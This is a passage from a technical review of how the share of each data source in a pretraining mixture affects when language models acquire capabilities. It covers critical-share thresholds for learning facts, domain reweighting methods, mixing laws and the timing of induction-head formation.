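Memorization can still take over after the induction head has formed, because it gives a lower loss on the training chains. A network that counts has to estimate a hundred transition probabilities from each sequence of 256 tokens. According to a short calculation that is not in the paper, this adds about 50 nats to the loss per sequence compared with knowing the probabilities. A network that has memorized K chains only has to identify which one it is seeing, which adds at most ln K nats, or 6.9 for 1,000 chains.

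This calculation also supports Gibson and colleagues' explanation for the upper boundary. At 7,000 chains, identification would still take only 8.9 nats, so memorization must fail for some reason other than too little benefit. They attribute the failure to limited capacity, mainly in the part of the network that converts a chain's identity into probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from that part of a simplified model lowered the boundary tenfold. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues also found that the time between the onset of pair counting and its replacement by memorization grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)². By that formula, the wait is 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000, so a run of ordinary length could easily end before pair counting disappears.

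The order in which the two solutions appear thus depends on which forms faster and which has the advantage in the long run. In the two-hop task, memorization forms quickly and can fit every training fact, but it takes more storage than the general solution. On Markov chains with K between the two boundaries, the general solution forms first but cannot reach as low a loss as a network that has memorized the chains.

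### Averages over seeds near a boundary

Near such boundaries, runs with identical data can have different outcomes. At K = 94, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks that differed only in seed. Some learned pair counting early, and the others had not learned it after 50,000 steps. The mean onset over the successful runs leaves out the failures, so it might not change even if a new mixture raised the success rate from 30% to 70%.

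Qin and colleagues saw the same kind of split. When 10% of the statements favoured the linear rule, the stable runs clustered around scores of 0% and 100%. Other runs never settled, so their final scores partly depended on when training stopped. They measured this instability by the average change in out-of-distribution accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, and found that it was greatest in the mixed datasets. Training loss and accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence did not reveal this instability, since both were stable and nearly identical across seeds.

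Medians can make a boundary look sharper than it is. Suppose 60% of runs learn the hierarchical rule under one mixture and 40% under another, and the rest learn the linear rule. If runs that learn the hierarchical rule score 100% and the others score 0%, the mean falls from 60% to 40%, but the median falls from 100% to 0%. Qin and colleagues report medians for the effect of a 1% admixture, so part of that sudden drop may come from using the median, although runs with intermediate scores would make this distortion smaller.

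A report is more informative if it gives the share of runs that reach a stated criterion and the onset times of those runs. Estimating that share takes many runs. If each run has an even chance of reaching the criterion, three runs with different seeds will all have the same outcome a quarter of the time, which would make the result look settled. Distinguishing a success rate of 40% from one of 60%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes nearly 100 runs of each mixture, about twice as many as Qin and colleagues used.

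## Threshold effects when specialised text is mixed into web text

In the experiments described so far, two solutions competed on the same examples. Unrelated sources of text can also compete, because a model has limited room to store what it learns. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and measured how many of the biographical facts a model stored. Here the biographies compete with other text that is worth learning, not with a shortcut. This competition can also prevent learning instead of just delaying it, so a small model may never learn the biographies, however long it trains.

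### A critical share and a critical size

Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random. Each time a biography appeared in training, its sentences were reordered and reworded. Gu and colleagues mixed the biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of over a trillion tokens of web text, or into the Pile, an older collection. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test a fact, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and required it to complete the sentence with the exact answer. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.44%.

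The table shows the results for 70 million parameters, 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, averaged over three seeds.

| Share of biographies in the mixture | Approximate appearances of each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

When a model with 410 million parameters was trained on web text mixed with 1.28 million biographies, its accuracy stayed near zero with biographies at up to 30% of the mixture and reached 80% when they made up 40%. Model size had a similar effect. At a fixed share of biographies, accuracy was near zero in the smallest models and rose quickly to over 60% once size passed a critical value. This critical size was lower when the share was higher.

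Exact-match scoring can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, but the transition also appeared in the validation loss. Results from the three seeds agreed closely, with a standard deviation of at most 3.1 percentage points, whereas at the boundaries in the experiments of Gibson and colleagues and Qin and colleagues, some runs succeeded and others failed. The seeds probably agreed more closely here because each accuracy is an average over 1.6 million separate facts. Gu and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat all their experiments with several seeds, so the thresholds for larger models are less certain.

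### Equal exposure, unequal learning

In the table, a higher share also means more appearances of each biography, so dilution could explain part of the pattern. In a further set of runs, Gu and colleagues kept the number of appearances at about 400 per biography by training the 70-million-parameter model on 64 billion tokens at a share of 20%, 32 billion at 40% and 16 billion at 80%. Accuracy was 0.5%, 40% and 87% respectively, whereas dilution alone would have produced equal accuracy in all three runs.

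Much longer training did not help at a share of 20%. The same model was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The 410-million-parameter model was near zero after 128 billion tokens and about 200 exposures to each biography.

At shares above 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in inverse proportion to the share, as expected from dilution alone, but at lower shares it grew much faster. Gu and colleagues fitted curves to the time needed to reach 40% accuracy at shares of 30% and above, then extrapolated to 25%. The actual time was more than 2.9 times the power-law estimate and more than twice the exponential estimate. Combined with the fitted curves, these ratios imply that reducing the share from 30% to 25% made learning take more than five times as long, whereas dilution alone would have made it take only a fifth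 longer.

These comparisons rule out a simple shortage of examples. The cause could still be limited capacity, which Gu and colleagues favour, or forgetting. At a share of 20%, the model processes twice as many tokens between appearances of a biography as at 40%, and the updates in between may erase what it learned. In earlier work that Gu and colleagues cite, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues conjectured from measured forgetting curves that a model may never learn a fact that appears too rarely.

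### Spending capacity where it lowers the loss most

The capacity explanation treats a fully trained model as the best possible predictor that can store M bits of information about its data. Suppose the biographies make up a share r of the mixture and each fact has frequency p within them. Storing one more bit about the biographies then lowers the average loss by

r · p

This value is the same for every bit until the model has stored all the facts, because all facts are equally common. Web text is different. It contains some very common patterns and many rare ones, so the first bits are worth a lot and later ones less. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A·M^(−α), one more bit lowers the average loss by

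(1 − r) · A · α · M^(−α−1)

The best predictor uses each bit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. As a hypothetical example, suppose all capacity is on web text and biographies make up 20% of the mixture. Another million bits would lower the average loss by 4 units if spent on web text and by 3 if spent on biographies, so the best allocation stores no biographies. At a share of 30%, the reductions are 3.5 for web text and 4.5 for biographies, so moving capacity to biographies lowers the loss. Every biography gives the same reduction, so if storing one lowers the loss, storing the rest nearly always does too. The reductions for web text and biographies are equal at a share of 25%, and a small increase in share across that point takes the best predictor from ignoring the biographies to learning the whole dataset.

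In general, the critical share satisfies

r/(1 − r) = Aα / (p · M^(α+1))

The total size of the dataset does not appear in this formula, so a model can fail to learn facts that it has room to store. A short calculation that is not in the paper gives about 46 bits per biography, or 14.6 million bits for 320,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that transformers trained long enough on only similar biographies store about 2 bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for 70 million parameters. The model at a 20% share therefore failed to learn facts that would have taken about a tenth of its capacity.

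The theory predicts a sharper transition than the experiment found. Moving a tenth of the capacity away from web text raises the value of the next bit of capacity for web text by only about 15%. So if learning starts when biographies make up 25% of the mixture, the model should know every biography by 28%, but its measured accuracy was 58% at a share of 45%. Some of the difference is probably because the theory assumes complete training, since the model reached 40% accuracy at a share of 30% when it trained for longer.

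Limited capacity is a poor explanation for the threshold in the largest models. Gu and colleagues also saw a critical share in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. That model was far below its capacity, because it had only 10,000 biographies to learn, or less than half a million bits, and trained on only a billion tokens. Forgetting or slow learning seems more likely at that size.

### How rare a fact can be

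By the same argument, a model of size M can learn a single fact only if the fact's frequency in the whole mixture exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/M^(α+1), so larger models can learn rarer facts. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of very unequal frequency, mixed them into web text at a share of 1%, and looked for the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold fell with model size as 1/M^1.152. The predicted exponent was 1.283, based on α = 0.283 from the loss on web text.

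For example, a model with 410 million parameters is 5.9 times as large as one with 70 million. With the measured exponent, its threshold frequency is lower by a factor of 5.9^1.152, or about 7.7. If the smaller model learns a fact only when it makes up at least one in a million training examples, the larger one can learn it at one in 7.7 million.

The improvement appears smaller in the runs of 32 billion tokens. The smaller model began to learn when each biography supplied about 0.8 to 0.9 millionths of the training tokens, and the larger one at about 0.25 to 0.28 millionths, a factor of three to four. The larger model had fewer training tokens per parameter, so it may have been further from the fully trained state that the theory describes.

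For real facts, Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the minimum popularity at which a model knew a fact fell as model size grew, roughly following a power law whose slope differed between families. The relationship is loose, and when they used it to estimate GPT-4's size, the 95% confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

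A threshold that depends on model size also makes small trial runs misleading. A small model may learn nothing from a dataset when a larger model would learn most of it at the same share of the training mixture.

### Calculation tasks

Gu and colleagues found similar transitions for two tasks that require a procedure. In the first, they took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. They mixed this collection into FineWeb-Edu at various shares. As either the share or the model size increased, accuracy on new slope questions stayed low and then rose quickly. At a share of 40%, a model reached 60% accuracy after seeing less than 5% of the possible problems, so it had learned more than a list of answers.

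The second task was to find the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99 by comparing them one at a time. A model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples, whereas always answering 99 would score about 26%.

The capacity explanation fits these tasks less well than biographies. One procedure solves every slope problem, so learning it should help the model far more per bit of capacity than memorising one person's birthday. These transitions could occur simply because the model learns a task later when it makes up a small share of the mixture. The runs with equal exposure rule this out only for the biographies.

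Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that when a model can store only a fixed amount of information, storing more about rules leaves less room for facts that follow no rule. They also show that if true claims are rare among plausible ones and follow no pattern, a model that stores R nats per fact and accepts every true claim must also accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false ones, or about 5% at R = 3.

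### Why fewer biographies can teach more

When a dataset's share of the training mixture is fixed, removing half its facts doubles how often each remaining fact appears, which can lift them all above the threshold. Gu and colleagues tested this with 410-million-parameter models trained on 32 billion tokens, 20% of them from biographies. The table gives accuracy on all 1.28 million biographies and estimated accuracy on those kept in the training data.

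| Biographies kept | Approximate appearances of each | Accuracy on the full set | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 50 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 720,000 | 89 | 39.8% | 71% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 320,000 | 200 | 23.5% | 94% |

Discarding 44% of the biographies raised the share of facts the model learned from almost none to 40%. More appearances alone do not explain the gain, because each biography also appeared about 200 times in the extended run on the full set at a 20% share, and the model learned almost nothing. With a quarter of the biographies and the same number of appearances, it learned 94% of the facts it was trained on.

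The loss on web text gives mixed evidence about the cause. With the full set of biographies at 20% of the mixture, the loss was only 0.001 higher than in a model trained without biographies. When the model learned a reduced set, the loss was about 0.02 higher, as one would expect if the biographies took capacity from web text. But with the full set at 30%, the loss was 0.054 higher, although the model learned almost no biographies.

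The second remedy is to restate facts compactly. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, each with ten paraphrases, and continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with biographies making up 10% of the mixture. They added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation, and kept the biography share fixed by making fewer passes through the data. Short entries take fewer tokens per fact, so each fact appears more often. Adding short entries equal to 10% of the original biography tokens doubled how often the facts appeared and quadrupled the number learned. With short entries equal to 30%, frequency tripled and the number learned rose twentyfold. Keeping a random half of the original biographies gave a fourfold gain.

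The test covered only the year and month of birth, which the short entries contain. The other biographical details appeared less often than before, and the test does not show whether the model learned fewer of them.

Another reason to remove facts is that a dataset can exceed a model's capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that the total a model memorizes then stays constant near its capacity, so it memorizes less of each item as the dataset grows. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found that models trained on more facts than they can hold know fewer facts than their capacity would allow, especially when some facts are much more common than others. They propose limiting the number of facts in the training data. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, removing facts helped even though the model could have held all of them.

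### When the other text is worthless

Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier studied a mixture in which the rest of the text contained almost nothing a model could learn. One eighth of the tokens came from a useful set of biographies, and the rest were filler drawn from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. Each useful biography appeared 100 times, as in a control run without the filler, but the model trained with filler stored only one twentieth as much useful knowledge per parameter.

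Longer training recovered most of the loss. With 300, 600 and 1,000 appearances, the model stored 3, 1.5 and 1.3 times less, respectively, than the control had stored after 100. But 1,000 appearances without filler give about twice as much stored knowledge as 100, so the model trained with filler for 1,000 appearances still stored about 2.6 times less than it would have without filler.

The filler is unlikely to have used up the model's capacity, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that the model learned a negligible amount from it. A more likely cause is that updates on unpredictable text disturb what the model has already stored. Two other results fit this explanation. Filler about only 1,000 people, which the model could quickly learn to predict, did no harm. And when every useful biography began with a special token, the loss of knowledge at 100 appearances fell from a factor of 20 to a factor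 of 2, perhaps because the model could then process the two kinds of text differently.

This may also explain why training longer helped here but not in the experiments of Gu and colleagues. Worthless text delays the storage of facts, but it contains nothing more useful for the model to store. Web text always contains more useful material, so a small model may never have capacity to spare for the biographies.

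### Repeating scarce text within generic text

Developers often have only a small amount of text in the language or field they care about, and repeat it throughout training. To find the best number of repetitions, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained models of 101 to 805 million parameters in over 2,000 runs. In the main experiments, the scarce text was 50 million to a billion tokens of German, and the rest was fresh English text. They measured loss on held-out German text.

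The loss first fell with repetition and then rose as the model overfitted. The best number of passes grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, compared with a common limit of about four when the whole dataset repeats. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the fresh English text, which slows overfitting. The best share of German text depends strongly on the length of the run. With 50 million German tokens, it was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. Each model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes.

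Their formula counts k passes over the scarce text as equivalent to

1 + c(1 − e^(−(k−1)/c))

passes over new text, where c is a fitted constant. If c were 10, for example, 20 passes would be worth 9.5. A loss formula then combines this amount with the generic text. Fitted to the first half of training, it explained 95% of the weighted variation in German loss in the second half. Predicting the largest model from the smaller ones was harder, with 65% explained. The shares it recommended wasted a median of 26% of training tokens compared with the best share, while a formula that ignored repetition wasted 88%.

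*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from DatologyAI, reports a similar benefit for music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. Models pretrained with 300 million tokens from one of these fields mixed in, at shares of up to 5%, needed up to 1.75 times less pretraining to reach a given loss after later specialised training. Smaller shares worked better in longer runs, because a large share repeats the specialised text too many times.

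Neither of these studies found a share below which specialised text was useless, probably because their tests average over many things the model has to learn. German text contains common words and grammar as well as rare facts, and each may have its own threshold. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly models sources as sharing common knowledge and differing in their rare knowledge. Loss on specialised text can therefore fall smoothly even if the model has stored none of the rarest facts in that text.

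The best number of repetitions also depends on the goal. Held-out loss was lowest after 15 to 20 passes, but the 410-million-parameter model of Gu and colleagues needed almost 90 appearances of each biography to learn it at a 20% share. If a real corpus states an important fact in many documents, 20 passes could be enough, but a fact stated only once could remain unlearned in a mixture chosen for the lowest loss.

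## Domain reweighting studies and what they say about timing

A developer mixing two sources can find a good split by trying several. Mixtures of 20 or 60 sources have too many possible combinations to try at full size, so researchers have developed methods that choose the weights from small training runs. They call this domain reweighting, where a domain is any source or topic with its own weight. With some of these methods, a model reaches a given level of average performance in far fewer training steps. That average doesn't show when any particular capability appeared, and most of the studies measure only loss or scores at the end of a run.

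### One small model that adjusts the weights

DoReMi, a method that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, chooses the weights in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and keep comparing its loss on each domain with the reference model's loss on the same text. The difference is the excess loss. Raise the weights of domains with a large excess loss and lower the others.
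3. Average the weights over the proxy's run and use them to train the large model.

Subtracting the reference loss keeps the method from putting too much weight on text that no model can predict. A domain full of serial numbers has a high loss but little excess loss, because the reference model cannot predict them either.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the domain weights for training a model with 8 billion parameters. They reported that the larger model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate on average than one trained with the default weights, and reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

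Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that these methods assume a mixture that ranks well for the small model will also rank well for the large one. This assumption is easier to test with many small runs than with a single proxy model whose domain weights keep changing.

### Many small runs and a fitted formula

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method used in developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For m domains, it works as follows:

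1. Train at least 3(m + 1) small models, each on a different fixed mixture, and test them on a set of tasks.
2. For each task, fit a formula that predicts the result from the mixture weights p₁, …, pₘ: c + exp(A₁p₁ + … + Aₘpₘ).
3. Find the weights with the best predicted average, subject to a penalty for moving far from the domains' natural proportions and a limit on how often any domain's data can repeat.

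The measure is bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length, so lower is better.

To test these choices, the researchers divided a web corpus into 24 topics and trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Rankings from proxies with 30 million parameters correlated at 0.90 with rankings from the large models, compared with 0.73 for proxies with one million. The number of runs needed to find a good mixture grew in proportion to the number of domains, whereas some earlier work had assumed it grew with the square. The recommended minimum for 24 topics is 75 runs. At 3 billion tokens each, these runs take about 7% of the compute of one large run, according to a calculation that is not in the paper.

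The best-fitting formula depended on the number of runs, and a different one fitted best with 25 runs, which may explain why earlier papers each recommended their own. The penalty in step 3 also improved the result. Without it, the optimizer chose the mixture with the best predicted score, but that mixture did worse in the large model because the predictions contain errors.

Developers add and remove data sources as they build a model, and recalculating every domain's weight after each change takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the relative weights of unchanged domains and recalculated only the rest. After five updates, which brought the number of domains to 64, this method improved on natural proportions by 11.6% and used 74% fewer small runs than full recalculation. Their best mixture from reused weights matched the natural mixture's final performance in about a third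 as many steps.

### Why fewer steps need not mean earlier onset

A mixture can improve the average sooner while delaying a particular capability. Suppose that, at some point in training, a new mixture improves nine of ten tasks by 0.05 bits per byte and worsens the tenth by 0.2. The average improves by 0.025, but the capability that the tenth task measures may appear later or not at all.

Bits per byte would be good for dating when a capability emerges because it registers partial progress, but the Olmix formulas use only each small run's final result. They also assume that performance changes smoothly with the weights, so they cannot represent a critical share below which a model learns almost nothing, as with the biographies mixed into web text.

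Gu and colleagues' results also suggest that a 30-million-parameter proxy could miss a capability that a larger model would acquire from the same mixture. The correlation of 0.90 doesn't rule this out, because it compares averages over 52 tasks.

### A mixing law with two sources of loss

Formulas that predict loss from mixture weights are known as mixing laws. Most are curves that happened to fit, but *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* derives one from a simplified model of learning. Under that law, the loss on a domain with mixture weight h, after training on D tokens in total, is approximately

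L = C + A(Dh)^(−a) + E

C is the capacity term, the loss that remains because the model is too small to learn the domain's rarer patterns. The sampling term shrinks as Dh, the number of tokens the model sees from the domain, grows. Its positive constants, A and a, depend on the domain. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove.

The capacity term depends on the model's size and on the whole mixture, because raising one domain's weight leaves less capacity for the others. Gu and colleagues explain their biography results in the same way.

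The law predicted the losses of billion-parameter models on 17 domains with an average error of 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier formula, and it needed only 85 fitted constants instead of 595. When the law was fitted only to models with 122 million parameters, the mixture derived from it for a billion-parameter model did as well as one chosen using runs at many sizes, including the target size.

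Because of the sampling term, domains that are harder to learn should get extra weight, so the best training mixture can differ from the mixture developers want the model to do well on. If capacity were the only constraint, the two would be identical. The best mixture also changes with scale. When a model with 700 million parameters was trained on 16 billion tokens, a mixture calculated for that scale gave a lower loss than one calculated for 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens.

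### From a loss level to an onset

The paper does not discuss onset, but its law gives a prediction if a capability appears when the loss on a relevant domain falls to some level L\*. Setting L equal to L\* and moving the other terms across gives

A(D\*h)^(−a) = L\* − E − C

and therefore

D\* = (1/h) · (A/(L\* − E − C))^(1/a)

where D\* is the number of training tokens at onset. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* uses a similar argument to derive a critical model size.

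If C stays fixed, doubling the domain's weight halves D\*, which matches the dilution benchmark. The difference L\* − E − C is the part of the loss at onset that more data could still remove. If C is large enough to make this difference zero or negative, no amount of training produces the capability.

As an example with invented numbers, let E = 1.5, L\* = 2.0, a = 0.5 and A = 0.6, with tokens counted in billions. If C = 0.3 at a weight of 10%, the gap L\* − E − C is 0.2, so the model needs (0.6/0.2)² = 9 billion tokens from the domain, or 90 billion in total.

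To see how the capacity term changes the result, suppose that the mixture has only one other domain, with the same capacity constants, and that the capacity term in each domain is inversely proportional to the capacity spent on it. The best split then gives each domain capacity in proportion to the square root of its weight, and the capacity term becomes

C = 0.075 · (1 + √((1 − h)/h))

The table shows the total number of tokens the model needs before the capability appears, both with the capacity term held fixed and with it recalculated for each weight.

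| Weight h | Capacity term C | Total tokens if C stays at 0.30 | Total tokens with C recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | 45 billion | 24 billion |
| 10% | 0.30 | 90 billion | 90 billion |
| 5% | 0.40 | 180 billion | 750 billion |
| 4% | 0.44 | 225 billion | 2,700 billion |
| 3% | just over 0.50 | 300 billion | never |

Halving the weight from 10% to 5% delays onset more than eightfold, although dilution accounts for only a factor of two. Gu and colleagues measured a similarly steep delay as the share of biographies approached its critical value. A larger model, with twice the capacity, would acquire the capability at a 3% weight after about 190 billion tokens, whereas the original model never acquires it at that weight.

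Raising one domain's weight delays capabilities in the other. When the first domain's weight rises from 10% to 20%, the second's falls from 90% to 80%. Dilution alone would delay a capability in the second domain by 12.5%. With the same constants, the law gives a delay of about 20%, because the second domain also loses capacity.

The derivation behind the law assumes a learning rate that declines to nearly zero by the end of training, and D is the total length of such a run. D\* is therefore the length of the shortest complete run that ends with the capability, which is not exactly an onset step. In a longer run, the learning rate is still high after D\* tokens, and the loss at that point is usually higher than at the end of the shorter run. The capability would then appear later than D\*.

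### Whether capabilities appear at a fixed loss

The derivation depends on L\* staying the same when the mixture changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* provides the best-known evidence for a fixed loss level. It reports results on twelve tasks for models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from early in training. On the other four (an English exam, a Chinese exam, and a set of mathematics problems in both languages), three models of very different sizes stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2. The other 28 models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens each, stayed near chance on these four tasks. On all twelve tasks, models with equal loss had roughly equal scores, whatever their size.

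All of these models trained on the same mixture, four parts English to one part Chinese. The experiment therefore supports a fixed threshold across model sizes and training lengths, but does not test whether the threshold holds when the data changes. The paper warns that losses on different corpora are not directly comparable, and suggests measuring every model on a common validation set. It also cites work by Shin and colleagues, who found that when the training corpus changes, lower loss does not always come with better in-context learning.

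In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for a fixed threshold in a more controlled setting. They trained small transformers of four sizes on several interleaved series of vectors. Each series had its own fixed rotation or reflection, which produced each vector from the previous one. A label marked the start of every segment, and when a label returned, the model had to resume the corresponding series where it had left off.

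Larger models learned to resume a series from its label after fewer examples. But in one version of the test, all four sizes learned to do this at about the same average squared error on held-out data, 0.065. In another version, the smallest model learned it at an error about 0.02 higher than the others. The ability to continue a series once its first new vector was visible emerged earlier, at an error slightly above 0.1.

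These two abilities used different mechanisms. When Daniels and colleagues replaced the returning label with the label of another series, the model's first prediction became much worse, but later predictions hardly changed. The model used the label only for the first vector, then recognized the series from the vectors themselves. In an earlier model, the smallest parts of the network that could make each of the two predictions shared no connections.

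The average error combines recall and continuation, so a threshold of 0.065 for recall probably holds only for that data. With longer segments, fewer predictions would depend on labels, and the average error could fall below 0.065 through better continuation alone, before the model could recall anything. The threshold also depends on the test. The model began to recall a series after about 15 million training examples when the context contained only that series, but after about 25 million when it contained five.

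Models with the same training loss can also use different mechanisms, as with Liao and Liang's recency and rarity rules and the two grammar rules that Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis studied. No level of training loss marks the onset of capabilities like these, because the loss is the same with and without the general mechanism.

A better choice for L\* is the loss on held-out text that only the general mechanism can predict. That loss falls when the capability appears and means the same thing under every mixture. However, it may stay flat and then drop suddenly, while the mixing law describes a smooth decline. The formula for D\* therefore works best for broad domain losses, which are the least specific to any one capability.

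### Fixed or changing weights

If capabilities develop at different times, the best mixture may change during training. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether developers should change the domain weights during training.

In *DAVINCI-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens and tracked its benchmark scores. General knowledge levelled off within the first trillion tokens, while code and science kept improving through the first 4 trillion. At that point, they reduced web text from 68% to 55% of the mixture, and increased code from 10% to 12% and science from 22% to 33%. Code and science scores began to rise faster again, and general knowledge held steady.

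The new mixture may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also switched to a declining learning rate when they changed the mixture. In separate tests later in training, a declining rate gave small but consistent gains over a constant one. A second change of weights, near 6 trillion tokens, brought only marginal improvement, which the researchers interpret as a sign that ordinary text could add little more. But this change was much smaller than the first, reducing web text by only four percentage points. Adding question-and-answer pairs at 30% of the mixture worked much better.

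The best share of these pairs also seemed to change during training. When the researchers first introduced them, code scores collapsed if the pairs made up more than 30% of the mixture. After a trillion tokens at 30%, however, raising the share to 70% brought code scores to 52.4, compared with 47.2 in a run that stayed at 30%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model first needed a balanced foundation, and that the early collapse came from having too few pairs about code.

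*MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found little reason to change the domain weights. It studied mid-training, a later stage in which developers train an already pretrained model on selected data. The method trains a separate copy of the model briefly on each domain, then averages the copies' parameters in different proportions. The proportions that give the best averaged model become the mixture for the full run. In a test on 12 mixtures, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking after real training.

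Wang and colleagues used this method to choose a mixture for 200 billion tokens of mid-training and repeated the search halfway through. The second search produced nearly the same weights, and switching to them made a negligible difference to the scores. They conclude that the best mixture is a stable property of the mid-training task.

The two results are compatible because they cover different stretches of training. The model in *MergeMix* had already seen 2 trillion tokens, and the two searches were only 100 billion tokens apart. *DAVINCI-LLM* covers training from the beginning, and its first change came after 4 trillion tokens. A good mixture could easily stay the same over the shorter period and change over the longer one.

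The method in *MergeMix* may also miss a capability that develops only when a model trains on several domains together, because averaging the copies leaves out most of the interaction between domains. Averaging is a good approximation to training on mixed data only while each copy stays close to the starting model.

*MergeMix* compares benchmark scores under two schedules, and *DAVINCI-LLM* tracks when scores stop rising. Neither study measures when a capability first appears. A plateau in general knowledge can help a developer decide when to reduce the share of web text, but it doesn't show whether more code at the start would have made programming ability appear sooner.

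## Onset in language models trained on natural text

Some researchers have directly measured when capabilities emerge in models trained on natural text, which the reweighting studies did not do. The timing seems to depend less on the data in these models than in the controlled experiments. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers defined onset, and part from how little the text varied between runs.

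### Batch size, context length and repetition

The most detailed measurements are of induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. In three series of runs, they varied the batch size (4 to 512 sequences), the context length (4 to 2,048 tokens) and the share of passages that contain a repeated pair of tokens. They defined onset as the first bend in the prefix-matching curve, and separately measured how steeply the curve rose after it.

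Larger batches and longer contexts both brought onset after fewer updates. Longer contexts also made the heads strengthen faster, and no heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues then fitted a law to 35 models, including larger ones of their own and six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Here N is the number of training tokens at onset, B the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in a sequence. For B = 128 and C = 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 21.3 and 13.9, so onset should come after about 170 million tokens, or 1,300 updates. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens needed by 55% but lowers the number of updates by 23%. Model size had no detectable effect on when onset occurred.

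The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but the counts span such a wide range that the law can still be well off for a single configuration. With B = 128 and C = 1,024, onset came after about 970 updates on average across three seeds. That is 127 million tokens, a quarter less than predicted. With B = 16 and C = 2,048, onset took about 50% more updates than predicted. Onset varied much less between seeds, with standard deviations of roughly 2% to 16% in the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated.

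### Stronger heads without a clearly earlier onset

In the repetition series, increasing the share of passages with repeated pairs did not significantly change the time to onset (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12), but it clearly made the heads strengthen faster (0.93, p = 0.002). This series is the hardest to reconcile with simple dilution, under which doubling that share would halve the time to onset. In a further run where only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, the heads never formed.

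This result is weak evidence that repetition has no effect on timing. The reported p-values imply only seven runs. With so few, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. The measured correlation is in the direction of earlier onset with more repetition. The passages were 64 tokens long, and if the batch size was 16, as in the context-length series, the law predicts onset near 16 million tokens. The saved checkpoints were 10 million tokens apart at that stage, so a moderate shift in onset could easily have gone unnoticed.

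The result also depends on dating onset by the first bend. Suppose two models both reach the bend at 20 million tokens, and their prefix-matching scores then rise by 0.03 and 0.015 per million tokens. Their onsets are identical if onset means the first bend. If it means a rise of 0.3, the first model reaches onset at 30 million tokens and the second at 40 million. A mixture that halves the slope without moving the bend therefore delays onset by a third under the second definition.

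One possible reason for the stable bend is that some of the circuit forms without repeated pairs. Attending to the previous token helps a model predict ordinary two-word sequences, so all text may train the earlier head, while only repeated pairs train the later one. Aoyama and colleagues did not test this explanation. They attribute the timing to the number of tokens per update and the slope to how often repeated pairs occur in training.

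### When repetition decides whether heads form

To find out how much repetition the heads need, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 more models on artificial sequences built from the word-pair statistics of web text. They varied frequency, which is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and reliability, which is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

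Heads formed only when both were high enough, and reliability mattered more. They never formed at a reliability of 10%, even when 90% of tokens were recurrences. With the two values swapped, they did form, although the number of repeated pairs was the same. The fitted boundary is

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

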